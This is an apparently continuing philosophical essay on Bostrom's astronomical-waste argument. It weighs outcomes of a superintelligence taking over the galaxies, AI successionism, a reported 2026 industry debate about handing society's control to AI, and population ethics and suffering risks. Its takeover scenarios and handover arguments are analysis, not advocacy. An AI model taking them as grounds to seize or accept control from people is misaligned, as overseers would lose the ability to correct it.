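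The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism. A person can accept that the next billion dollars would do the most good in AI safety without believing that the far future should decide every policy question, or that it would still take priority for funding after much more spending.

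### Why AI became the main application

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom discussed existential risk in general. He mentioned the Singularity only as one way people already alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. AI has since become the main application of his argument because a superintelligence could prevent the expansion into space, carry it out, and determine the values that guide it, whereas an asteroid could only prevent it.

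The expansion is probably the least important of the three. Bostrom and colleagues expect strongly superintelligent AI to develop self-copying probes for travel between galaxies within some years. But according to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that human intelligence may already be enough for a patient, united and unopposed civilisation to take over much of the accessible universe. AI might therefore mainly affect how soon the expansion begins, and on Bostrom's own argument the timing matters very little.

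The values are more important because they bear on premise 5. Greaves and MacAskill respond to the worry that the effects of present actions will fade by arguing that some conditions, which they call persistent states, tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world is about to enter one of two such states, one much better than the other, and people can change the odds of which one it enters, the effects of their actions will not fade.

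Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill argue that rule by a superintelligence would be another, for much the same reasons that MacAskill gives for expecting value lock-in. The superintelligence might have taken control for its own purposes, or an authoritarian leader might have built it to continue his ideology after his death. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, people who influence the goals of the first superintelligences could affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. Premise 5 would then be much easier to believe about their influence than about an ordinary change of law or policy.

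But AI also makes it less clear what the argument recommends. In 2003 Bostrom described safety as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". This is a reasonable description for asteroids and pandemics, since only a civilisation that survives them can settle the stars. But a superintelligence that killed everyone might settle the stars efficiently and use their matter to make paperclips. That would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, so someone trying to prevent one cannot simply maximise the chance of settlement.

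## What would count as losing the galaxies to AI

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies as they are, but if a hostile superintelligence settled them, the loss would depend on its goals and whether it could feel anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that machines that wiped us out would carry on a civilisation from Earth. Someone who cared only that some such civilisation survived would therefore have no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend.

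If Hanson and colleagues are right about expanding alien civilisations, aliens would eventually reach many of the galaxies that an asteroid had left empty by wiping out humanity, and might do something good there. A hostile superintelligence could get there first and keep everyone else out. An AI catastrophe could therefore be better or worse for the galaxies than an asteroid.

### Five outcomes

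The table compares what happens to the galaxies. It leaves out the deaths of people now alive, which nearly everyone would count as a terrible loss.

| Outcome | What the galaxies hold | Who sees a loss | Who may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | Nothing, unless aliens arrive | Anyone who wants good lives or intelligence to spread | People who think nobody loses by never existing; people who mainly fear suffering |
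| Expansion by a mind without experience or worthwhile aims | Machinery and its products | Nearly everyone who wanted the galaxies used well | People who value intelligence or complexity in any form |
| Expansion by a flourishing non-human successor | Good lives, none of them human | De Garis's Terrans, who put humanity first | Anyone who counts well-being whatever its species |
| Humans alive with a tiny share | Mostly the AI's projects | People who want humans to direct their own future | People who care mainly about those now alive |
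| Humans in charge with mediocre values | Human projects of middling worth | People who think the best futures are far better than ordinary good ones | People who think a decent human future is nearly as good as any |

The first two outcomes are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, but the third is not. Whether the fourth is one depends on what the AI does with the other galaxies. If it kept a few humans as we keep pandas and made nothing of value elsewhere, it would have wasted almost all of the universe's potential. If it filled the other galaxies with happy minds, someone who simply adds up well-being would call the result a great success.

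The second outcome could come about because a machine feels nothing, or because it has experiences but cares only about something like paperclips. An unconscious society might still have a long history, strange customs and something like art. A person who values beauty or knowledge for its own sake might prefer that to bare rock, while someone who thinks only experience matters would value the two equally.

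### The case that AI would leave a wasteland

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It argues that the machine would very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones. Human extinction alone would not waste the galaxies, since a machine that killed us might still make something wonderful. People who expect the galaxies to be wasted therefore need further arguments about goals and consciousness.

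Training rewards a system for doing well at tasks, and the system keeps whatever drives happen to produce good scores. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures who love music and invented contraception. An AI's drives might be just as loosely connected to what its training rewarded. People also want many things, including friendship, fairness and surprise, and a future that left out one of them might be much worse. An AI that shared most of these values but not the desire for surprise might fill a galaxy with the same pleasant experience, repeated for a billion years.

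On this argument, even aliens would probably use the galaxies better than a badly trained AI would. A species that evolved in groups would probably share some of our values, because it would have had reasons to care for its young and deal fairly with its neighbours. An AI trained to be good at tasks has no such history.

The argument about consciousness is that a machine may be effective without being conscious. A hypothetical device could take random actions, check whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and if not, turn back time and try again. From outside it would seem to build factories, launch probes and fight off attackers with great cunning, because it would erase every history in which those things failed to happen. Yet it would neither think nor feel. Nobody can build such a device, but it shows that getting results doesn't require having experiences. If human consciousness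 is an accident of how our brains evolved, minds that became intelligent by another route might lack it.

Even if most possible goals are bad, it doesn't follow that an AI's goals will be. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out in a related discussion that almost every way of arranging matter fails to make a working car, but this doesn't mean General Motors will fail to make one. AI developers don't pick goals at random either. They train their systems on human writing, which may pass on some human concerns. The disagreement is about how much control training gives developers over those goals. A car company can crash-test its cars before selling them, but nobody can safely test what a superintelligence does once no one can stop it.

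The argument about consciousness is weaker. It shows that a successful machine could lack experiences, which is a reason for serious doubt about whether the machines people build will have them, but it gives little support for a confident prediction that they won't.

### Worthy successors

Some people would welcome the third outcome. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. The case for this view is largely Goertzel's Cosmist argument that minds matter for what they can think and feel, whatever their species. Supporters can also point to parents, who often find their children's values baffling, though few conclude that the children should not have existed.

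Many people who want to stop AI agree with much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares want the galaxies full of entities who care about one another, and don't insist that they be human. They differ from successionists mainly in thinking that a successor built now would almost certainly not be worth having. Someone can welcome minds very unlike ours and still think a galaxy of happy creatures is better than a galaxy of paperclips.

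Others seem less particular about the successor. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and Elon Musk, who called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Neither remark, as quoted, depends on what the successor would be like. Davis's argument has the same flaw as Prisco's appeal to the will of the universe, because even if evolution did lead to silicon, that would not make silicon our purpose.

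Nobody knows how to tell whether a successor is worthy, which is a practical problem even for a careful successionist. A system trained on human writing will talk fluently about its feelings whether or not it has any. Its aims might also be good at first but change as it redesigned itself, when there might be no humans left to notice.

Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it makes the position look rarer than it is. Many people who reject it still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us, such as people who have merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. Torres regards this too as support for human extinction. The line between the third and fifth outcomes is blurred, since it would be hard to say whether the distant descendants of a copied mind were human. But Torres's description makes it harder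 to see the large difference between people who choose to change and people whom a machine kills.

### Alive, with almost nothing

One can also argue that the fourth outcome, permanent disempowerment, is the most likely. The argument starts from the assumption that AI trained on human writing will care about people at least slightly, perhaps as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if we found one. Most people would want to spare the octopuses if doing so required almost no sacrifice, but wouldn't give them most of the Earth.

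A superintelligence could spare humanity by giving up very little. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the sun's energy, which is like fifty dollars to someone with a hundred billion. Leaving us the whole solar system would mean giving up one star out of about 4 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence would also have little reason to treat us badly. People make farm animals suffer because they want meat and eggs from them, but humans would have nothing that a superintelligence needed.

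The first highly capable AI systems might help to preserve this mild concern. They would face their own alignment problem, because a more powerful successor might not share their goals. They might therefore hold off on building one until they knew how to control it. But they might be as reckless as their makers, or be in the same race.

One objection is that caring slightly may not be enough. Very rich people could give fifty dollars to almost anyone without noticing, yet most people never receive it. Humans have also let many species go extinct that they could have saved cheaply. One reply is that a billionaire has millions of possible recipients to choose from, while there is only one humanity, and that people do spend money on saving pandas.

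The machine might lose more from delay than from forgone sunlight. On Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about one galaxy in five billion out of reach. If protecting the Earth held up the expansion by ten years, the machine would lose one in 500 million of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, which is nearly a trillion times what the solar system is worth to it. That is still proportionally only as much as two hundred dollars to a person with a hundred billion, but it suggests that we would be in most danger at the very beginning. It is unclear whether protecting the Earth would cause any delay, since Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs only the planet Mercury.

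The way to preserve humanity with the fewest resources might be to store human DNA and records of human culture, then recreate people later. An AI that did this could use the Earth for something else, and humanity would survive, but everyone now alive would be dead.

If the machine spared the people who are alive, they might live extremely well. One solar system has room for a hundred billion happy people for as long as the sun lasts, so someone who cares mainly about the present generation might be delighted. Someone who adds up well-being across the cosmos would say the same outcome loses nearly all the well-being that was possible, unless the machine does something good with the other stars. Teslo has a different objection, that comfortable people who no longer decide where their civilisation is going have lost much of what was worth saving, however many stars they have.

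### Survival with poor values

The fifth outcome is the hardest to reconcile with Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that civilisation might survive yet achieve only a small part of what it could, so improving the values that guide expansion may matter as much as surviving.

Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. If it does, people with good values will control a tenth of the galaxies, and the rest will go to waste. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to this. Raising the well-used share from 10% to 11% adds 0.8 points, eight times as much. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether raising the well-used share by a point is as easy as raising the chance of survival by a point. But the smaller the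 well-used share is, the more it matters to increase it, compared with increasing the chance of survival.

The essay suggests that governments could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, so that nobody divides up the galaxies before people have thought about how to use them. It also suggests that major treaties on space or on the rights of digital minds could lapse unless countries renewed them, and that governments could make sure no single country or company controls advanced AI. Delaying advanced AI might also help by giving people more time to reflect.

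A defender of Maxipok could fairly say that reducing existential risk always included preventing a civilisation from wasting nine-tenths of its galaxies, since that is surely a drastic loss. But raising the share that isn't wasted from 10% to 11% is not a drastic change, and it need not turn a catastrophe into an OK outcome, wherever one draws the line between the two.

Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and that any decent surviving civilisation would come close to it. The limit would then have to fall within a narrow range, high enough that today's world is not already near it but low enough that few surviving civilisations would fall far short. It would also be strange if helping someone today mattered less because happy aliens in other galaxies had already used up most of the limit. Even people who accept a limit on how good things can get may doubt that there is one on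 how bad they can get.

A defender could also argue from the opposite direction, that the best use of a star is thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. Any future short of the best would then be nearly worthless, and only the chance of reaching the best would matter. The evidence on this is thin and mixed, and the essay takes no position. In one survey the essay cites, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus does, which suggests that pleasure may also level off.

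Even if the best use of the galaxies is thousands of times better than ordinary good uses, Maxipok does not follow. If several groups divide up the galaxies and one group puts its 30% of the stars to the best use, the future has about 30% of its possible value. The premise also implies that a galaxy of ordinarily happy humans would be nearly as great a waste as a galaxy of paperclips, which many people will take as a reason to doubt it.

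The last defence is that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. The reply is MacAskill's case for value lock-in, and the essay considers lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. This estimate is a judgement, but anyone who rejects it and thinks that only the end of civilisation has lasting effects would also have to give up on alignment.

### Handing over by choice

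People might give a superintelligence control, so it might not need to seize it. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should do this. None of them mentioned galaxies in the remarks the press reported, but whoever is in charge when expansion into space begins will probably decide its purpose.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and added, "I despise the silent consensus." He argued that people who hold this view would have predicted far more unemployment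 by now than there is. But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), marked as his own opinion.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and quoted past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In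 a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

Two of Anthropic's rivals defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Musk was more resigned and said humans would become "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology to link human brains to computers.

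Amodei disputed Axios's report the same day, but Axios stood by it. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with this criticism.

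Amodei's distinction is clear for a car or a drug, but less clear when the task is building the next AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model. Amodei accepts that such automation may need limits. Settling a galaxy would be an even harder case, because people might assign the task, but machines billions of light years away would have to make nearly all the decisions.

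Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is a rough impression at best, because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay.

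Some people openly defend a handover. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". An aligned AI would probably use the galaxies better than any human government, and it might leave many decisions to us. Teslo doubts that anyone could confirm the AI's benevolence, and she does not see where most of humanity would have consented. Forethought's worry about lock-in also applies, because people might be unable to take back control if the AI turned out to have mediocre values.

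Mowshowitz thinks opponents of a handover have no workable plan either. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, wants to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail on the current path, and Mowshowitz points out that it would require limiting the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to do. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is no worse than a handover.

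## Is the absence of future lives a loss?

Suppose a couple decides not to have a child who would be happy. Most people would say the couple has wronged nobody, because there is no child to complain. As the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) wrote in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, "non-existent people are not just a special kind of people".

It is harder to say whether the world is worse without the child. Bostrom's argument depends on it being at least slightly worse, because leaving a galaxy empty is like repeating the couple's decision an enormous number of times. If the world lacks nothing when they stay childless, it is hard to see what an empty galaxy lacks.

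Much later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson still denies that parents benefit a child by creating it, since nobody existed to receive the benefit. But he thinks it is normally good that people with good lives exist, and that this is some reason to have children, though not a duty. Carlsmith (2021) goes further in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, and holds that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very significant for that person.

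Population ethics is the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Greaves and Ord (2017) give formulas for the main views in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*.

| View | Value of an outcome | What one more happy life adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Average well-being × number of people | The well-being in that life |
| Average | Average well-being | Something only if it raises the average |
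| Critical level | (Average well-being − c) × number of people | Something only if the life is better than the threshold c |
| Variable value | Average well-being × g(number of people), where g rises towards a limit | Less and less as the population grows |
| Presentism | Total well-being of past and present people | Nothing |
| Necessitarianism | Total well-being of people who will exist whatever we choose | Nothing |

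The last two are person-affecting views. Every view in the table has implications that most people find hard to accept.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, ten billion lives worth 100 units each have a combined value of 10¹². A population of 10¹⁵ with lives worth 0.01 units each has a combined value of 10¹³, which makes it ten times better even though every life in it is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It used to be a purely theoretical problem, but 10¹⁵ people is a tiny fraction of what Bostrom thinks the cosmic endowment could support.

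It is surprisingly difficult to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument of Parfit's that goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with ten billion people at 100.
2. Add ten billion others at 60, without affecting anyone who was already there. This hardly seems to make things worse.
3. Put all twenty billion at 85 instead. The average has risen from 80 and the inequality has gone, so this seems better.

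The result is a larger population with a lower quality of life than the original ten billion had. Repeating the steps eventually leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

Parfit suggested that the best things in life might be worth more than any amount of "muzak and potatoes". But a very good day can turn into a poor one through a long series of tiny changes, each no worse than a pinprick. If no number of poor days can make up for enough very good ones, then somewhere in the series there must be two almost identical kinds of day where enough of one is better than any number of the other.

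The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has worse problems. It implies that one person in constant torment is worse than millions of people in very slightly milder torment. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, reports several proofs, each showing that no view can satisfy all of a set of intuitively compelling conditions. The alternatives to the total view therefore face serious objections too, which makes an objection to the total view a weaker reason to reject it than it first appears.

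### Making people happy, or making happy people

Narveson's best-known remark is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Ordinary policy seems to reflect this view. The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Frick (2014) in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, points out that a safer road saves people who will have descendants, whose total well-being will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Nobody counts the descendants' well-being when deciding whether to improve the road. Broome argued against neutrality for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

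A person-affecting view turns this intuition into a theory on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, if the galaxies stay empty, nobody is worse off, except perhaps people alive now who might have lived to enjoy them.

The difficulty is the non-identity problem. Suppose a pregnant woman has an illness that will disable her child unless she takes a simple treatment. Clearly she should take it, since the child will be better off. Another woman is not yet pregnant, and has an illness that will disable any child she conceives now. If she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her disabled child can't say that waiting would have been better for them, because they would never have existed.

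The same problem affects nearly every decision about the far future, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Suppose one way of developing AI leads to galaxies full of wonderful lives and another leads to galaxies full of mediocre ones, and no one would exist in both futures. On a strict person-affecting view, neither future is better. This is probably harder to believe than the claim that an empty galaxy is no loss. If it were true, we would also have much less reason to care which values guide an expansion that will happen anyway.

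*The problem with person-affecting views* makes a related objection. Suppose we could create a person with a decent life, create the same person with a much better life, or not create her at all. If creating her is neutral in both cases, each life is exactly as good as no life, so the two lives are equally good, which is plainly false. A defender can reply that "neutral" means the outcomes cannot be ranked, rather than that they are equal. That avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance on whether to create her or whether to settle a galaxy.

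### The asymmetry

If possible people don't count at all, there is nothing wrong with creating miserable ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates this by reversing Narveson's remark to say that we are against making people miserable but not against making miserable people. Narveson rejects this conclusion, as does nearly everyone else.

Many people believe that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It fits common sense very well, but it is hard to justify. If a child's future misery is a reason against having the child, it is unclear why the child's future happiness isn't a reason in favour.

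Frick answers by comparing having children with making promises. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. In the same way, he argues, our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. A couple who have a happy child act consistently with these reasons, and so do a couple who have no child. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child are like someone who makes a promise knowing they will break it.

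*Against Conditional Beneficence* says that many people regard a later paper of Frick's as the best defence of the asymmetry, but argues that this paper confuses two distinctions between kinds of reason. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise his account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones. The comparison with promises describes fairly well what many people already believe, but someone who thinks a happy life is good in itself has little reason to accept that it is like a kept promise.

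Teruji Thomas explains that the asymmetry is also hard to reconcile with expected value when the future is uncertain. Suppose any child has a 99% chance of a life worth +100 and a 1% chance of one worth −100. If misery counts and happiness doesn't, every birth has an expected value of −1, and nobody should have children. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* avoids this conclusion by separating reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. Suffering in a possible life gives a requiring reason not to create it, while happiness gives a permitting reason to create it. People may then have children or settle galaxies, but they do nothing wrong if they decline.

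Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival, and considers the idea that humanity is valuable in itself. Someone who accepted this idea could regard extinction as a terrible loss without counting the absence of future lives as a loss. But humanity can survive in one galaxy as well as in four billion, so the idea is a much better reason to prevent extinction than to expand.

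### Doing without the total view

Bostrom's argument requires only that a significant part of what is good adds up across galaxies. Suppose that 99% of the value of the first settled galaxy comes from things that more galaxies would not increase, such as the survival of human culture, and 1% comes from happiness, which adds up. If the first galaxy is worth 1, four billion galaxies are worth about 40 million, and nearly all of that value comes from happiness.

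Even the average view may give great weight to survival. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* points out that the average should include everyone our choices don't affect, such as past animals and any distant aliens. In its main example, ten billion people live now at a well-being of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people would live at 2. Without this background population, adding the future people is only about twice as valuable as raising present people from 1 to 1.5. With a background population of 10¹³ at zero, a cautious figure for past mammals after adjusting for their brains and lifespans, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With a background population of 10²⁰, it is about 40 million times as valuable, almost exactly the same as if we simply added up well-being.

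This happens because present people are too small a share of such a large population to change the average much, while 10¹⁷ future people can. But the result depends on how well the background population lives. If distant aliens were happier than our descendants would be, then on the average view our descendants would make things worse. According to the paper, total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could also manipulate average utilitarians in ours by breeding quintillions of small animals with bland lives and sending proof. It seems odd for the case against human extinction to depend on the happiness of prehistoric mice, and many people will take this as a reason to reject the average view.

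Someone unsure which view is right might weigh each by how likely they think it is to be right. Greaves and Ord consider settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on every planet, living half as well. To make this possible, people on Earth give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. Settlement would add the equivalent of a billion years of Earth's well-being and take away ten. By this method, anyone who thinks the total view has more than about a one in 100 million chance of being right, compared with a person-affecting view, should favour settlement.

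The obvious objection to this method is that the view with the biggest numbers decides the outcome, however unlikely that view is. Greaves and Ord accept that this would sometimes be absurd, since a minute chance that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not decide anything. They think the total view is different, because it has serious defenders and an honest enquirer should probably give it a credence of at least 1%. That answer is reasonable in their example of a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction, where the method needs a credence of about 1%. It is less convincing with 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, when almost any credence above zero would be enough. Greaves and Ord don't consider it unreasonable to reject the method for this reason.

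The method also needs a common unit. Suppose one population has four people with a welfare of 50 each, and another has sixteen with 25 each. The second is better by 200 on the total view, and the first is better by 25 on the average view, so someone who finds the two views equally likely would choose the second. But the average view doesn't imply that one of its units equals one of the total view's. If its units were multiplied by a million, the same person would choose the first population. Greaves and Ord's result for settlement assumes that a benefit to a living person counts equally on both views. If the units are instead set to give each view equal influence, they find that the total view may or may not prevail.

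Large stakes don't always favour expansion, either. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, observes that the stakes on asymmetric views also grow without limit. Someone who gives some credence to such a view and some to the total view therefore faces enormous stakes on both, and one may favour expansion while the other opposes it.

### If value has a ceiling

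Perhaps a second flourishing galaxy adds less value than the first. If the first is worth 1 and each further galaxy adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2. The total could also grow without limit but ever more slowly, for example by one unit each time the number of galaxies rises tenfold.

| Settled galaxies | Linear value | Slowing, no ceiling | Capped value |
|---|---|---|---|
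| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.998 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 10.6 | 2 |
| A one-in-a-thousand chance of 4 billion | 4 million | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Only someone with the linear view should choose the gamble in the last row over one galaxy for certain. On the capped view, losing all four billion galaxies is only twice as bad as losing one, and a universe ten times larger would hardly raise the stakes.

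Capped views have their own difficulties, especially with suffering. If each galaxy also contains misery worth −0.001, and misery adds up without limit, then each galaxy from the eleventh on makes things worse, and having more than 2,000 is worse than having none, although every galaxy is as happy as the first. Capping the badness of misery too would avoid this, but then adding another galaxy of torture would eventually hardly matter.

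In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) found it surprisingly hard to specify a plausible moral view, even one with a ceiling, on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach. Much of the ordinary case for AI safety still holds with a ceiling, since on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that case would hold even if nobody ever left Earth.

### Is our universe too small to care about?

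Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a stranger doubt in 2014. He described a bet that could suit both a total utilitarian and an egoist who don't yet know whether the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computer operations or vastly more. If the universe is small, the utilitarian pays the egoist $1 million, and if it is vast, the egoist pays the utilitarian $100,000. The utilitarian accepts these poor odds because money could do so much more good in a vast universe.

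Dai then applied this to a single person who is unsure about ethics. One proposal is for such a person to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability. Delegates for the total view would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a vast one. Cosmology now suggests that ours is the small one, so perhaps the person should act as if the trade had happened and stop caring about astronomical waste.

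Dai asked this as a question and said that he still seemed to care. In the follow-up *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he allows that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. Nobody made the trade, and it is controversial whether people should honour bargains they would have made but didn't. We also know less about the size of the universe than the argument requires. If dark energy fades enough, there may be no fixed limit on how far a civilisation can travel, and it would be too early to settle the bet. Still, Dai's argument usefully corrects the assumption that caring about scale must favour our galaxies, since someone who cares about scale above all might care more about larger universes.

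### Lives a million years away

Distance in time might also make future lives count for less. At a constant discount rate r, a benefit t years from now is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same benefit today. At 1% a year, a benefit a million years away is worth about one part in 10⁴³²¹ of the same benefit today. At 0.01% a year, Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives would still count for as much as hundreds of trillions of present lives if they were a million years away, but for practically nothing if they were ten million years away. Most reachable galaxies are billions of light years away, so lives there would count for practically nothing at either rate.

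Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting well-being just because it comes later, and few other philosophers defend the practice. Suffering is just as bad in one century as in another. Discounting also leads to absurd conclusions. A Roman who discounted at 1% a year would have had to judge one death in his own time worse than 400 million deaths two thousand years later.

Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and an extra dollar usually matters less to someone richer. They may also discount a future benefit because the people who would enjoy it might never exist. But none of these reasons implies that a person's happiness matters less just because it comes later.

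Someone might still feel a special concern for their own generation, as parents do for their children, but this doesn't require a discount rate that compounds every year. If present people counted a thousand times as much as anyone later, 10⁵⁸ future lives would still count as much as 10⁵⁵ present ones.

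## Would filling the galaxies be good?

Bostrom argues for settling the galaxies by multiplying an enormous number of lives by the value of each one. If the average life had even slightly negative value, the same calculation would make settlement a catastrophe. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that the lives would be worth living, but most minds in a settled galaxy might be nothing like people and might have no say in what happens to them.

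### More minds, more misery

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates about a 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents, even if humans or their descendants carry it out. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution, or military planners might simulate wars, in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. An advanced AI might also run vast numbers of small learning programs, some of which might resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik thinks the largest source of suffering may be something nobody has thought of yet.

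His estimate depends mainly on energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, while a Dyson swarm could use much of it to run minds. If a star supported a billion times as much mental activity as before, total suffering would fall only if the painful share of that activity fell more than a billionfold. On this reasoning, expansion would probably add suffering even if the settlers rescued every suffering wild animal they found on other worlds.

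However, the 70% covers only suffering, not happiness. The philosopher Gottlieb (2023) points out in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that, almost trivially, more beings who can suffer will mean more suffering. He would call it a suffering catastrophe only if lives on the whole were vastly worse than they would otherwise have been.

Gottlieb describes a way to weigh happiness against suffering, which he takes from the researcher David Althaus. You decide how many people would have to live in a utopia before you would create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. If your answer is a million, you need 10,000 very happy lives to make up for one of extreme suffering. You should then welcome a future that you expect to contain 100,000 such happy lives for each terrible one, but not a future with only 1,000.

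Some people answer that no number would be enough. The strictest version of negative utilitarianism, a family of views that give priority to reducing suffering, treats happiness as neutral. On this view, an empty galaxy is as good as a galaxy can be, and the only reason to settle one is to prevent suffering elsewhere. Gottlieb finds a milder version more plausible, in which happiness counts but suffering counts for more. This version could favour or oppose expansion, depending on how much happiness and suffering the future would contain.

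A future can contain a great deal of suffering without being an existential catastrophe. Suppose it has 10³⁵ happy people and 10²⁵ miserable ones. Someone who judges a future by its total well-being would call this a triumph, since there are ten billion happy people for every miserable one. But the miserable people would still outnumber everyone alive today by about a million billion to one.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, because it makes a future more likely but often does little to make that future good. People who mainly fear suffering would usually do better to try to influence what kind of future we get.

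### Would a capable civilisation avoid it?

Optimists reply that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Gottlieb accepts that some people are sadists and that others do terrible things for an ideology, but he thinks that much suffering is a by-product of doing things cheaply. Factory farms exist because people like meat, and most customers would be happy with meat from a laboratory if it tasted as good and cost no more. Raising cattle in a space colony would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to develop such substitutes. As technology improves, people should more often be able to get what they want without hurting anyone, and even a weak dislike of cruelty might then end most of it.

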